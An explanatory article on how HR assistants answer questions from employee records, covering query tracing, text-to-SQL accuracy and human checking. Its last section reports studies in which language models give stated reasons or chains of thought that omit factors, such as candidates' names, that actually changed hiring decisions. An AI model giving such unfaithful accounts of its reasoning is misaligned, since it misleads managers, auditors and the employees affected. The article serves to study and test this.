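# Explainability of AI tools used over workplace employee records

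## How assistants answer questions from employee records

Explainability is the degree to which people can find out how an automated system arrived at its output. It has recently become relevant to human resources (HR) departments because employers have begun to use conversational AI tools with their personnel files. Such a tool, called an HR assistant, takes a question in ordinary language and answers it from staff records, which cover pay, absence, performance reviews, skills, and sometimes a calculated score for how likely someone is to leave. The reviewer, usually a manager or an HR professional, reads the answer and decides whether to accept it.

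Kalff and Simbeck (2026), in *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?*, trace HR technology from the labour-saving office machines of the 1960s and 1970s, through the HR databases that arrived with the personal computer, to the "HR analytics" of the 2000s, which meant statistics on fairly small data sets. Machine learning followed, and then generative AI after the public release of ChatGPT in 2022. For much of that history, a manager who wanted a figure asked an analyst who knew the database, chose the filters and could defend them if the figure looked odd. An HR assistant sets the filters in seconds and gives the manager a few sentences of fluent prose, so the software must also provide a way to check the filters.

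### Three questions from one manager

Take an invented case. A manager at a mid-sized company opens the HR assistant and types three questions:

- (a) How high was staff turnover last year?
- (b) Should I promote Dana, who has been on my team for four years?
- (c) How likely is Dana to resign?

The replies are different kinds of claim, though they may look much the same on the screen. Turnover has a correct value once somebody has defined it, commonly as the number of people who left during a period divided by the average headcount. There is no correct value for whether Dana deserves promotion, since two sensible managers could agree on every fact in the file and still disagree because one cares more about sales and the other about mentoring. The resignation question calls for a forecast, which is hard to check for one person even afterwards. If the assistant gives a 30% chance and Dana stays,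 the 30% may have been right or badly wrong.

### From the question to the answer

The most detailed public descriptions of how these products work come from the companies that sell them, so the account below is the vendors' own, written for customers and their IT departments.

Ciphr, a supplier of HR software whose assistant was still in beta in July 2026, describes the assistant as having four layers. The user types a question into a chat window inside the HR system. A processing layer identifies the user and works out which records that user may see, and a language model interprets the question. The software then queries the live HR data and returns the answer in plain language. The assistant's only permission rules are those of the HR system, so a line manager can see her team's data and an employee only his own. It covers people and organisation records, pay and absence, skills and qualifications,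 holiday entitlement, and payments and allowances, but it has no access to Ciphr's separate payroll, benefits and learning products. If Dana's latest course is recorded only in the learning system, the assistant can report her qualifications exactly as the HR system holds them and still mislead a reader about what she can do.

Visier, which sells analytics software for workforce data, gives a finer breakdown of its assistant, Vee, in Visier's *Vee Architecture, Privacy, and Security*. In the newer version of the product, the turnover question would travel roughly like this:

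1. Visier's server sends the question and the earlier chat to a language model from an outside supplier (Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT).
2. The model writes a plan for retrieving data. For Visier's own example, "Do we have a retention problem?", the plan covers the retention rate and the reasons people gave for leaving over the past 12 months.
3. The server adds a description of what this customer's database contains, and the model turns the plan into a generated query, the instruction that the database software will execute. Many products use the standard database language SQL for this; Visier has its own query functions.
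4. The server validates the query and runs it, within the limits of what this manager may see.
5. The resulting figures go back to the model. If the model's output calls for more data, the cycle starts again. Otherwise the model writes the reply and attaches citations to the data.

The language model writes a query that determines what to compute, and the database software runs it. The software calculates the turnover rate with the same arithmetic each time, and the model then puts the result into words. The query can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing.

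The records an assistant uses can change its answer, and sometimes ordinary product features, such as access permissions, determine which records those are. In an example from Visier, two employees ask, "What is the turnover rate?" One has access to all the company's data and gets 0.47%, while the other is allowed to see only the Asia–Pacific region and gets 0.80%. Each figure is correct for the records used. A shield icon beside the second answer indicates that permissions have narrowed it, and clicking the icon shows how. Without the icon, the second employee could easily mistake 0.80% for the turnover rate of the whole company.

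Field names cause similar trouble. According to Visier's *What Vee Can Do*, if someone asks for the number of managers in each department and the customer's database has no field called "Department", Vee uses the closest match, which might be the organisation hierarchy or the cost-centre hierarchy. These can group the same people quite differently. The newer version also stores each user's clarifications from earlier chats, normally for 90 days. If a manager has explained that "David" means David Jones, Vee will apply that later. So two managers with the same permissions can ask the same question and get answers about different people.

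Assistants answer some questions by searching HR documents, such as handbooks, pay policies and promotion criteria, rather than by querying a database. According to SAP, its assistant, Joule, retrieves the relevant policy material, ranks it and summarises it. The assistant from BambooHR, another HR software firm, checks which files the employee has permission to open and answers only from those. If Dana's manager asked for the company's formal promotion criteria, the assistant would search the documents, and its answer could be checked against a passage in one of them.

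In April 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) connected its general workplace assistant, Amazon Quick, to Vee. AWS's *Amazon Quick now integrates with Visier’s Vee agent for workforce intelligence* (2026) describes how Quick passes workforce questions to Vee and returns the answer together with budgets, policies and plans from the customer's other files. To trace a figure in such an answer, a manager would have to follow it back through both assistants.

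The answer to the promotion question depends more on the language model. Vendors' HR products mostly don't give a verdict on the employee. SAP's SuccessFactors suite gives managers AI-generated insights for pay discussions: year-on-year changes in salary, tenure, earlier promotions, and where the person's pay sits within the range for the role. Another tool, described in SAP's *Introducing the Project Team Orientation (PTO)*, analyses performance data and drafts talking points for the manager's conversation with an employee. But a manager with a general-purpose assistant can ask for a verdict. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) describes a manager who has an internal tool score a team member's "communication effectiveness" from 1 to 10 based on Outlook emails and Teams chats. The names in its examples are made up, but the paper calls the stories "not uncommon" in offices and on trading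 floors.

Suppose an assistant returns the number 7 based on an employee's emails. No database field stores that number, and no formula produced it. A reviewer can check whether the emails exist, but the assistant can explain how it got from the emails to the number only by generating more text with a language model.

The resignation question may also involve a predictive model. This is a statistical model, fitted to the records of employees who left and employees who stayed, that turns a current employee's data into a score. The assistant then only fetches the score and reports it. Visier's *Ask Vee* recommends a question of this type to its users: "Which high performers have the greatest risk of leaving in the next year?"

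The meaning of the score varies by product. Workday's Peakon software estimates attrition risk and reports it by segment, or group of staff. Its lowest band, "minimal", means that the segment's risk is in the bottom 10% of the organisation. Because the band is a rank, a segment could be rated "minimal" even if half the company's workforce were about to quit. An assistant that turned this band into "Dana is unlikely to resign" would be presenting a group's rank as one person's probability of resigning, and a reader could not tell this from the answer.

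### What the explanation has to contain

For the turnover figure, the manager needs a source trace showing which records went in, which filters applied, and what calculation produced the result. A note such as "Permanent staff only, January to December, dismissals included" provides most of what a useful trace needs. Somebody else could then run the same calculation and either get the same number or find out why not. The citations that Visier attaches to each insight provide part of this trace, since clicking one opens the underlying chart or the definition of the metric.

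A source trace helps less with the promotion question. It can confirm that Dana's last review contains the sentence in the assistant's reply, but accurate quotations can support a poor judgment. The manager therefore also needs to know which criteria counted, what evidence bore on each, and what decided the outcome. Assistants provide this as stated reasons, which are text a language model generates to justify its recommendation. These reasons may not match what actually produced the recommendation.

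An explanation of Dana's resignation score has to cover what the number measures and over what period, how often similar scores have been right, and which facts about her raised or lowered it. Two common techniques address the last of these. Feature attribution divides the score among the input facts, and a counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have altered the result ("if Dana had received a pay rise last year, her score would have been low").

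An explanation of any form can succeed or fail in two separate ways. The first is faithfulness, which means that the explanation identifies the factors that actually changed the output. Suppose an assistant advises against promoting Dana and gives as its reason that she missed her sales target in two quarters. A tester edits a copy of her file to show that she met the target, then asks again. If the assistant now recommends promoting her, the reason it gave was faithful. A careful tester would repeat this several times, since language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

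An explanation is plausible if the reader finds it convincing. Suppose the assistant explains its advice against Dana by citing "limited leadership experience", and the manager is convinced. When a tester adds two years of team leadership to Dana's file, the advice stays at no, but when the tester changes Dana's contract from part-time to full-time, it becomes yes. The explanation was therefore plausible but unfaithful. A manager can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, whereas testing faithfulness takes access to the system, an altered file and some patience. In an ordinary working day, the reviewer sees only how plausible an explanation is.

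A post-hoc explanation is one written in a separate step after the output exists. For example, according to Visier's documentation, when a user requests an explanation of a finished analysis, the server sends the analysis, its data and instructions to a language model, which writes the explanation. That model did not compute the charts it describes. A generated query, by contrast, is part of the process that produced the output, because the database ran it. A post-hoc explanation can be completely accurate, but because it is produced separately, readers have reason to want a check that it matches the process it describes.

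SAP's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a guideline for the company's product designers, distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single output such as one chart or one chat reply, from global ones, which cover matters like the model's training data and the handling of personal data. Employers may be tempted to offer a global explanation where a local one is needed. The steps in Visier's documentation are a decent global explanation of Vee, but they don't explain why Dana's manager got the answer he did.

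### Who needs it

SAP's guideline lists several audiences for explanations, including people who make decisions with AI and "decision subjects", who are affected by those decisions even if they never use the tool. In Dana's case, three people want different things from an explanation.

The manager reviewing an answer has to check it before acting on it, probably within a few minutes. SAP tells its designers that laws require human oversight of AI outputs, especially in high-risk situations. This kind of oversight depends on whether the manager can spot a mistake in time. A short trace of the answer's sources that clearly shows any unusual filter would help the manager more than ten pages explaining the method.

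Dana did not type the question and may not know that anyone did. She needs a list of the facts about her that affected the answer, specific enough to dispute. She might notice, for example, that the absence total includes three weeks of parental leave, or that the review in the file belongs to another employee named Dana. The law in some places entitles her to part of this information. Employers can't always forward her what the manager saw, because his version may include her colleagues' pay and ratings, which she isn't permitted to see.

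An internal or regulatory auditor who reviews an answer months later has to reconstruct what happened. This requires the manager's exact question, the manager's permissions at the time, the generated query, the data as it was then, the model version, the reply, and a record of what the manager did with it. Rerunning the question is no substitute. Ciphr, for example, stresses that its assistant answers from live data and keeps no cached copy. That gives managers the current data they want, but it also means that the same question asked months later will draw on different records.

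### How many managers use such tools

Official surveys measure broader categories that include HR assistants, but the assistants' share of those categories is unknown. The figures are therefore best read as upper limits and context.

Survey data put a rough ceiling of about 7% on the share of US firms using AI for human resources. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The Census Bureau's questionnaire covered 15 functions, including human resources, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026). The three most common functions among AI-using firms were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). HR was not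 in the top three, so at most 41% of AI-using firms used AI for it, and the true share may be well below that. Most of the firms counted are small, so the estimate is a poor guide to large employers with an HR department and thousands of records to query. Only about 10% of the businesses in the sample responded, and the Bureau labels the data experimental.

In a German study, Kalff and Simbeck combined interviews and group discussions with a survey of 410 respondents. They found that HR departments adopted AI mainly for efficiency, using it to take over repetitive, low-value tasks. That purpose fits the turnover question much better than the two about Dana.

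Surveys of algorithmic management are broader, because the term covers any software that automates or supports a manager's tasks, with or without AI. Their results depend heavily on who is surveyed. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), cites one 2024 survey in which 14.5% of EU firms used such tools and another in which they affected 42.3% of EU workers. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that 24% of EU workers have their schedules set automatically and 21% their tasks, while other forms of algorithmic management are much rarer. In the same survey, 30% of workers used AI in their jobs, most often for writing and translation.

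Managers report much higher adoption. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). In the United States, 90% said their firms had adopted at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. Shift-scheduling software alone is enough to count, which is much of the reason these figures are so high. Adoption of tools for evaluating workers, the type closest to the questions about Dana, was 90% in the United States, 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan.

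The OECD also found that 60% of the managers who used the tools thought their own decisions had improved. Yet 27% said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28% said it was unclear who would be accountable for a wrong one. Nearly two-thirds had at least one such concern. If both sets of questions went to the same managers, at least a quarter of them must have thought that the software improved their decisions while also having a concern about it.

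## Tracing a factual answer to its records and calculation

The answer to the manager's turnover question is the easiest of the three to trace, because database software calculates it. But the number depends on how the query defines turnover, which the manager didn't specify. For example, an invented firm had 100 employees on 1 January 2025 and 140 on 31 December. Twelve people left during the year, including three who retired.

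### Building the query

The assistant first has to choose which tables to query. This is hard because a large employer may have one list of leavers from payroll, another from an HR system it has since replaced, and a third that someone in reporting updates by hand. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (Chen, Bundele and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chatbot at LinkedIn does this. The chatbot searches millions of tables and serves product managers, engineers and operations staff rather than HR. It first retrieves 20 candidate tables, partly by comparing the question with table descriptions and with queries that people wrote earlier. A language model then scores each candidate's relevance from 1 to 10, and the top seven go to the model that writes the query.

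Suppose the HR assistant settles on three tables. One lists leavers, with each person's last day and a code for the reason. Another gives the meaning of each code, and the third holds the headcount for each date. The generated query might look like this:

```sql
SELECT 100.0 * COUNT(*) /
       (SELECT AVG(staff) FROM headcount
        WHERE day IN ('2025-01-01', '2025-12-31')) AS turnover_pct
FROM leavers
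JOIN leaving_reasons ON leaving_reasons.code = leavers.reason_code
WHERE leavers.last_day BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31'
  AND leaving_reasons.label <> 'Retirement';
```

*NLI4DB* (Liu and Xu, 2025), a review of such systems, describes the translation as placing the database items that match the question into the right clauses. Here the SELECT clause holds the calculation, which divides the number of leavers by the average headcount and multiplies by 100. The FROM clause names the table of leavers. The JOIN clause connects each leaver's code to its meaning, since the code alone doesn't show who retired. The WHERE clause holds the filters, including a pair of dates for "last year".

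The manager didn't ask for the retirement filter in the last line. The model added it, perhaps because an earlier query in its instructions had one.

The database returns 7.5, and the model writes, "Staff turnover last year was 7.5%." A plain-language restatement of the query would be "People whose last day fell in 2025, excluding retirements, as a percentage of average headcount (the mean of the headcounts on 1 January and 31 December)."

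Software can catch some mistakes before the manager sees anything. LinkedIn's chatbot has the database software check whether a query is valid, and a model then repairs any faults, for up to two rounds. In Chen and colleagues' tests, these repairs and better table selection together raised the share of valid queries from 66% to 96%. The share that a grading model rated correct or nearly correct rose only from 46% to 48%. The fact that a query ran therefore gives a manager little assurance that its answer is correct.

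### Three turnover rates for one firm

If somebody deletes the retirement filter, the same query counts all 12 leavers and returns 10%. If they also remove 31 December from the headcount dates, the query divides by the opening headcount alone and returns 12%.

| Definition | Leavers | Headcount | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leavers, opening headcount | 12 | 100 | 12% |
| All leavers, average headcount | 12 | 120 | 10% |
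| Without retirements, average headcount | 9 | 120 | 7.5% |

Each of these is a defensible way to measure turnover. The choice of headcount matters so much here because the firm grew quickly. It must have hired 52 people to end the year at 140 after losing 12. Even "average headcount" can be calculated in more than one way. If most of the 52 joined in November, the average of twelve monthly counts would be much closer to 100 than to 120, and turnover would be closer to 12% than to 10%.

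A citation to the staff tables would open the same records for all three answers, so it doesn't show how each one was calculated. The source trace therefore also has to state who counted as a leaver, which headcount the query divided by, and what dates it covered. Without these details, a manager who compares this year's 12% with last year's 7.5% may report a rise that comes entirely from a change of formula.

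Different parts of a company can also use the same term differently. Chen and colleagues report that at LinkedIn, "click-through rate" has different meanings for people who work on notifications and people who work on search. Their chatbot shows the query with comments, an explanation, the tables it used, and a list of assumptions for the user to verify. In an HR assistant, the most useful part of this output might be an assumption such as "retirements do not count as turnover."

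### Faults that a trace reveals or hides

A trace makes a wrong filter easy to spot. If the query covers April to March but the manager wanted the calendar year, the manager can see the mismatch in the dates. A trace can also expose an outdated record, provided it includes the date of the data. If one of the twelve leavers left on 30 December but HR didn't enter the departure until 9 January, an answer from 2 January would count only 11. The note "data as of 2 January" would at least give the manager a reason to ask again.

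Access permissions can remove rows from a count without changing the query text, which makes their effect harder to see. A marker such as Visier's shield icon can show that rows were removed, but the software can't name the missing people without disclosing what the permissions protect.

A trace also lists only what the assistant found. In LinkedIn's tests, the chatbot's queries included 78% of the tables that appeared in the experts' reference queries. Suppose our firm had bought a small company in 2025 and kept its leavers in a separate table. If the assistant never retrieved that table, the total would be too low even though every item in the trace was accurate.

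Blank fields cause an error that is harder to notice. The JOIN in the query above keeps only leavers whose reason code has a match in the table of reasons. If two of the nine people who didn't retire have no code, they drop out, and turnover falls from 7.5% to 5.8%. The restatement still reads "excluding retirements", so a reader would have no reason to doubt it. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) plants blanks like these in test databases because the resulting errors produce no warning. It also notes that Oracle's database software treats an empty piece of text as a missing value, while other major databases do not, so the same query can give different results on two systems holding the same records.

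The restatement may not match the query. Software can use fixed rules to turn each clause of the query into a phrase, and the resulting text is stiff but accurate if the rules are right. A language model writes more readable text, but it can leave out a filter or mention one that isn't there. In LinkedIn's chatbot, a single model response contains the query, the explanation and the assumptions, and later steps may repair the query. Such a design has to update the explanation after each repair, or the explanation will describe a different query from the one that produced the answer.

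Suppose the restatement includes "excluding retirements" but the query has no such filter. The manager would take 10% for the rate without retirements, when that rate is 7.5%. Someone who reads SQL could find the mistake in the query, and anyone else could find it by opening the list of people behind the figure and seeing that three of the twelve had retired. For this second check, the assistant must show individual rows and the manager must have permission to view them.

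### Citations in answers from documents

When an assistant answers from documents such as past reviews, there is no query to inspect. In a common design, the software labels the passages it retrieves and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes the answer and attaches labels to its sentences. The model generates these labels too, so they may be wrong, like any other part of the answer.

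Suppose the assistant tells Dana's manager, "Dana mentored three junior colleagues", and cites her 2024 review. The manager can open the review and look for the passage. If it is there, the statement is as reliable as the review, which is often all the manager needs.

Even if the review supports the answer, the model may not have used it. The manager may have mentioned the three colleagues earlier in the chat, and the model could have repeated what he said, then attached a document that happened to agree. He would mistake the answer for independent confirmation. An auditor who wants to know which documents shaped the answer would also be misled, even though every cited document supports it.

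Testing whether the model used Dana's 2024 review works like the faithfulness test on Dana's file. A tester changes "three" to "five" in a copy of the review, asks the same question in a fresh chat, and sees whether the answer changes. Deleting the review is a weaker test because, if Dana's 2023 review also mentions the three colleagues, the answer may still include the sentence even though the model drew on the 2024 review the first time.

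A sentence with an accurate citation can also mislead by omission. For example, the 2024 review might go on to record that two of the three colleagues asked for a different mentor. A reader who checked only the cited sentence would miss this, so a useful citation opens the document at the passage and shows the text around it.

### How often the query is right

Researchers test these systems on benchmarks, where each question comes with a database and an expert's reference query. An answer usually counts as correct if the system's query returns the same results as the reference query. Chen and colleagues report that the best score on Spider, an older benchmark whose databases average about five tables, rose from 54% in 2020 to over 90% in late 2023.

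Accuracy falls on databases that resemble a real business's. Mishra and colleagues built six artificial databases covering sales, university records, investment, healthcare, banking and insurance, so their results don't cover applicants or employees. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026, was 87.4% accurate on databases of 10 tables, 74.9% on those of about 50, and 68.7% on those of about 170. These percentages exclude queries that failed to run, so the share of all questions answered correctly is the same or lower.

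*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the work of an HR assistant. Its 1,066 questions come from one company's real data, and 124 of them concern human resources, including joiners and leavers, performance reviews, promotion and benefits. Answering 96% of the questions requires information that is in neither the question nor the database, such as an internal definition or a reporting rule. The best of the eight systems tested was Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4.6), a coding tool that can run a query and revise it. It answered 6.8% of the questions correctly from the question and database alone, 15.9% when it also had the relevant company document, and 21.4% when experts had picked out the relevant rules.

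The HR questions were the easiest group, and most had short reference queries. The eight systems still averaged only 30.4% on them with the experts' hints. With the full HR documents instead of the hints, their average was slightly lower than with neither.

Accuracy was 69% in one benchmark and 16% in another, even though much of the work in both used the same model. The databases and tests differ, so the exact size of the gap doesn't mean much, but the kinds of questions may explain part of it. Mishra and colleagues wrote questions whose meaning a specialist could state unambiguously, while many of the questions in *EntSQL* can't be answered without the company's own rules. That fits the turnover example, where the SQL is simple and the difficulty is deciding what to count.

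People struggle with this too. On a sample of 212 questions, experts who wrote the queries themselves got 33.5% right without the documents and 46.2% with them. When both were given the relevant rules, the experts got 84.0% right and Claude Code got 20.3%. So it is hard for anyone to find the right rule in a long document, but experts can usually apply the rule once they have it, while Claude Code often failed even then.

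A trace can show most of the faults. Liao and colleagues sorted 982 failed queries from one model, Qwen 3.6 Max, and found a wrong filter in 54.6% of them. Another 14.4% covered the wrong scope, such as the wrong period or organisational unit, and 10.0% combined the figures wrongly, for instance by dividing by the wrong total. LinkedIn's experts found a similar pattern when they reviewed 124 of their chatbot's answers to questions about the company's products. They rated 53% correct or close to it. The most common complaint was an incorrect filter, at 24%, while only 4% had an incorrect join. That chatbot ran on models from 2024, so the 53% is probably out of date. But most of the newer Qwen failures also involved filters, so a reviewer with only a minute for a trace should check the filters.

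Benchmark scores also need to be read with caution. *GROUND* (2026) notes that neither Spider nor BIRD, another widely used benchmark, makes approved company metrics, required filters or row-level permissions a main part of the test. A well-formed turnover query could still be misleading if it mishandled any of these. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) also reports widespread errors in the reference answers for parts of BIRD and of Spider 2.0, a harder successor to Spider, so a lead of a few points on such a leaderboard may not mean that one system is better than another.

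### How well people check the answer

If the software gets many queries wrong, the accuracy of the final answer depends heavily on the person reading the result. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, studied 20 people who already knew SQL, a mix of working analysts and graduate students. Ten used a commercial tool that used GPT-4o to turn questions into visible, editable SQL, and the other ten wrote their own SQL. Everyone had the same 12 tasks, with hints about which columns to use. The data covered books, countries and US legislators, so the results don't concern applicants or employees.

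Participants using the AI tool took 31% less time per question but answered 46% correctly, compared with 64% for those who wrote the SQL themselves. With so few participants, the accuracy gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points without one session in which the tool kept timing out. Participants gave about as many correct answers per hour with the tool (4.6) as without it (4.2).

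An early version of the paper reported the opposite accuracy result. Ipeirotis and Zheng dropped that result because they could not trace the figures back to graded answers.

Most of the wrong answers in both groups came from queries that ran normally and returned a believable result. One task asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people using the tool submitted a query that also matched the surname Adams, so they got 39 authors when the reference answer was 21.

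Participants' satisfaction was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Only four people in the AI group had usable recordings. They said something positive about their progress on 23 tasks, and 10 of those tasks ended in a wrong answer. The study does not show how often users catch the tool's errors, because the researchers didn't plant known errors or record each query before people edited it. These participants could also read the SQL, whereas most managers can't and would have to rely on the restatement.

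Evidence on whether restatements help is mixed. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe a 2024 experiment in which step-by-step explanations and other aids did not make users significantly faster or more accurate than editing the generated SQL directly, although non-experts found the explanations more useful. SQLucid, an interface that explains the query in plain language, had better results. It uses highlighting to show how users' words correspond to parts of the query, and it lets users edit the explanation. In a test with 30 people, users completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid, compared with 56% and 67% with two older tools, and the gap between novices and experts narrowed. Explanations probably help more when each phrase is linked to the part of the query it describes.

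In a much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform, to check figures against their source. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" ("Scope 3" is a category of indirect emissions), and had to mark the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the figures themselves, without AI, and planted errors modelled on ones that language models had made in earlier work.

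The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. Participants judged about two-thirds of the seven correctly, and their success depended heavily on the type of error:

| Planted error | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits, so that the figure did not match the table | 82% |
| Real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

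Random guessing would have caught half of the errors in the last row. Most people evidently saw that the number in the statement matched one in the table and accepted it, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Participants spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), which suggests that they did not hesitate over the errors they missed.

Beck and colleagues also found that a bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, and neither did showing three wrong figures at the start instead of three right ones. When participants had to type in the correct value for each error they flagged, they flagged fewer figures. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so overall accuracy hardly changed (68% with the extra step, 66% without).

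These people were not HR professionals, and emissions reporting has unfamiliar rules. An experienced HR analyst would surely do better on turnover, but a line manager who asks about it once a year might not. He would probably notice if the assistant reported 75% instead of 7.5%, and he could spot a figure for 2024 by comparing it with the table. But he couldn't tell from the rows behind the figure whether retirements should count, because that depends on the rules for calculating turnover.

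Displaying the definition alone is therefore unlikely to be enough. The employer could store one approved definition of turnover and have the software compare each generated query with it. The manager would then see a line such as "This figure excludes retirements; the company's standard definition includes them." Managers can notice a stated difference much more easily than they can recall a rule, but somebody in HR still has to decide what the standard definition is.

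## Whether the assistant's stated reasons are the real ones

When an assistant writes "I would not promote Dana yet, because her leadership experience is limited," no log shows which facts in her file determined the verdict. The language model generates the reason in the same way as the verdict. A turnover figure, by contrast, comes from a query that someone can read.

### How a model writes a reason

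A language model produces text in small pieces, each about a word long or shorter. Before each piece, it converts all the text so far into numbers and calculates how likely every possible next piece is. That text includes the manager's question, Dana's file, the vendor's instructions and whatever the model has already written. The software picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice is usually partly random, so answers can differ from run to run.

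If the assistant says "no" before explaining why, the model writes its reasons with that "no" already in the text, so it gives the kind of reasons that usually follow a refusal. Managers who turn down a promotion in writing cite leadership, results or readiness. They rarely write that the person was on parental leave, even if that influenced them. A model that learned from such documents will probably give the same respectable reasons, whatever influenced its verdict.

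Many newer models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer and can therefore affect it. But Dana's file stays in the model's input throughout, so an entry about parental leave can influence both the reasoning and the final yes or no without the word "leave" ever appearing. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early demonstration that a chain of thought can leave out information that changed the answer.

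### The change-one-fact test

Editing one fact in a copy of Dana's file, as in the example of the missed sales target, shows whether a reason the assistant gave was faithful. To look for a factor it didn't give, a tester has to run both versions many times and also read what the assistant wrote. With invented numbers, the test might go like this:

1. The tester makes two copies of Dana's file that are identical except that one records six months of parental leave.
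2. She asks "Should I promote Dana?" 200 times with each copy, always in a fresh chat. The assistant answers yes in 62% of runs without the leave entry and in 50% of runs with it.
3. She reads the 200 explanations from the runs with the entry and counts how many mention leave. None do.

The 12-point gap is probably real, but 200 runs are too few to measure it precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 22 points. With only 20 runs of each copy, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

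The assistant refused 76 times without the entry and 100 times with it, so the entry accounts for about 24 of the 100 refusals, but nobody can tell which ones. Every refusal comes with a reason other than the entry. That reason may be true of Dana, and her manager will see only one of the refusals.

The counting in step 3 takes judgment. A keyword search for "leave" would miss "She has had little recent contact with clients", which may describe the leave in other words. A mention also doesn't prove much by itself, because the assistant might write "I have disregarded her parental leave" even when the leave changed its answer.

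The tester also has to edit any other records that reflect the leave. If the tester deletes the leave entry but the file still shows 130 days of absence, the assistant may react to the unexplained absence, and the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the leave.

The answer to a yes-or-no question can stay the same even when a model's assessment changes. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 artificial resumes for 14 jobs, so their results concern applicants. They removed the evidence for three required qualifications from a resume for a software engineering job. One model, MiniMax-M3, lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100 but still shortlisted the resume every time. A tester who had asked only for yes or no would have concluded that the three qualifications had no effect on the model's assessment, so asking for a score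 too is worthwhile.

The test also finds only the factors that somebody thinks to try. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated version in which software proposes factors and tests them. The software reports a factor only if it makes a statistically significant difference to the decisions and rarely appears in the model's stated reasons in the pairs where the decision differed. The significance threshold gets stricter as more factors are tested, because at the usual 5% level about one irrelevant factor in twenty would pass by chance. The tasks were hiring, lending and university admissions. Nobody seems to have published a comparable search on promotion decisions, which would have to test factors such as part-time hours, sick leave and a past grievance.

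### Hidden influences in hiring decisions

The most thorough use of the change-one-fact test on hiring is in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks gave language models real resumes from IT workers and asked them to decide whether to interview each person. They changed only the name and pronouns, so that the same resume seemed to belong to a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, and the results are averages over the four.

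With a bare prompt, the instructions worked, and the gaps between groups were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its locations and the culture description from its careers page. In some versions, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over White candidates and of women over men. For Mistral Small, a model whose internals are public, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. The gap stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted passages about welcoming people from all backgrounds from the careers page text of Meta, one of the companies they used, so those passages probably don't explain its direction.

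When GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to answer with a single word, Meta's company description produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote a chain of thought first, but came back when the prompt also required a highly selective process. So an employer can't assume that an assistant is fair just because it writes out its reasoning.

The reasoning did not reveal the gaps either. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They examined Claude 4 Sonnet most closely, in a setup where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 resumes, changing the name changed the decision, and the reasoning never acknowledged this. One or two of these changes might be chance, but the overall gap is much harder to attribute to chance.

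One of these pairs shows how well an explanation can hide the effect of a name. The resume described about 20 years of IT experience, mostly in the military. Under the name Tamika Williams, the model's explanation cited the military background and unpolished layout, described the skills as transferable, and recommended an interview. Under the name Todd Baker, it cited the same background and layout as reasons to keep him out of the top tier. Either explanation would satisfy a recruiter who read it alone. The facts in both are accurate, and only the weight given to them differs.

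Removing names from files doesn't solve this, because other seemingly neutral facts can carry information about a protected trait and so act as proxies for it. Karvonen and Marks took the names out and added one line about membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college may also suggest prestige or region, so this is weaker evidence of bias than the results with names. Personnel files hold many more potential proxies than a resume, since they record benefits, leave, working hours and sometimes years of managers' comments.

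These findings cover only applicants and models from 2024 and 2025, and most of the prompts lacked a detailed job description. For promotion decisions, I am more confident that the reasoning would still not mention race or gender than that the gap would have the same size or direction.

### The direction of the bias isn't stable

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a much larger name test in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, with 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for each of 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap found in a large field experiment with real employers. Every model released since 2024 either showed no clear racial gap or favoured candidates with typically Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points,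 while ten of the twelve newer models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear racial or gender gap.

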